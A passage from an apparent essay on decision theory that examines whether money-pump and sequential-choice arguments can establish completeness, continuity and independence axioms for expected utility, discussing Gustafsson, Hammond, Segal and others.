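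The condition still assumes a lot about accepting bets. A bet that is acceptable alone must remain acceptable alongside another bet that offsets it. Buying and selling prices must also be equal, because an act X is anticomonotonic with −X. If X is as good as x, then selling X for x must be as good as doing nothing.

The Choquet chooser who gives each of two states a weight of 0.3 violates this condition. They pay at most 30 cents for a $1 ticket on either state, but want at least 70 cents to sell one. Exactly one of the two tickets pays out, so they gain at least 40 cents whether they buy both or sell both. Since they face no sure loss on these tickets, the threat of one gives them no reason to adopt a single price.

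### Completeness, continuity and the range of options

The restricted theorems show that coherence requires expected utility only if rationality also requires the structural axioms. The proof by Principi and colleagues relies on every act having a sure equivalent, but someone with gaps in their preferences may not be able to name one for every act.

In 2020, Gustafsson doubted that sequential arguments could establish completeness, but he gives one in his later book. Suppose someone can't rank two jobs, even after a small pay cut in the first. They might swap the first job for the second, and then the second for the first at the lower pay. They don't have to make both trades, and they can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one they gave up. Gustafsson replies that past options give them no reason to choose differently now. The argument for completeness therefore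 relies on the same disputed premise as the argument for independence.

Hammond's theorem appears to derive completeness, but it assumes a decision rule that always yields at least one acceptable option. In the discussion of Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the result shows only that a complete ranking can describe a person's behaviour. If two options are both acceptable under the rule, they are ranked as equally good, but someone who couldn't compare them and picked arbitrarily would act in the same way.

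Continuity matters more when independence is weaker. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, derives full independence from his premises without continuity, and needs continuity only for the next step, to a form of expected utility. Segal needs continuity even to get full independence. In one of his examples, a person ranks lotteries by their mean and breaks ties against any lottery whose chance of $0 is between one third and two thirds. A 90% chance of $10 is then as good as a 10% chance of $90, but a half-and-half mixture of the two has a 50% chance of $0, so it is worse than either. These preferences violate full independence but satisfy Segal's axiom.

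A money pump can't exploit this person, who would never pay a cent to act on a tie-break, since that would lower the mean. But Gustafsson's argument, which involves no payment, does apply to them, because their tie-breaks can produce strict reversals. Their choices differ from those of someone who maximises expected money only when two means are equal, so the continuity that Segal's theorem needs has little practical importance here.

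In a larger violation of continuity, someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death for the second bar. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers only what it calls "almost a money-pump argument" against such preferences, which is that this person will pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. That seems foolish unless death is infinitely worse than losing the money, and the argument doesn't show that it is irrational to think so.

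The theorem on spherical preferences also assumes unlimited gains and losses, and rationality can't require that such payoffs exist. A defender of the coherence claim could ask people to rank imaginary acts with these payoffs. Someone who faces payoffs of at most $5 and prefers acts nearer to (10, 10, 10) would then have to violate either monotonicity or orthogonal independence. But they could violate orthogonal independence and keep all their preferences among the acts they actually face. Segal's theorem and Principi and colleagues' result for preferences avoid this problem because both allow bounded outcomes.

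### Pragmatic arguments for orthogonal independence

Neither Chambers and Echenique nor Gustafsson gives a pragmatic argument for orthogonal independence itself. For monetary acts, no argument based on exploitation could work, because a person can violate the axiom and still maximise expected utility. The person with utility −2^(−m) discussed earlier violates it by declining a bet but accepting it after an orthogonal shift. Since this person maximises expected utility, they satisfy full independence for lotteries and pass every sequential test above.

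For lotteries, a sequential argument can support some orthogonal shifts. If a shift replaces a prize that two lotteries share, a first draw can decide whether the chooser gets that prize or chooses between the remaining parts of the lotteries. Mononen's theorem requires only shifts of this kind. But a defender of expected utility who accepts this reasoning can use a similar sequential argument to support full independence directly, and so does not need the weaker axiom.
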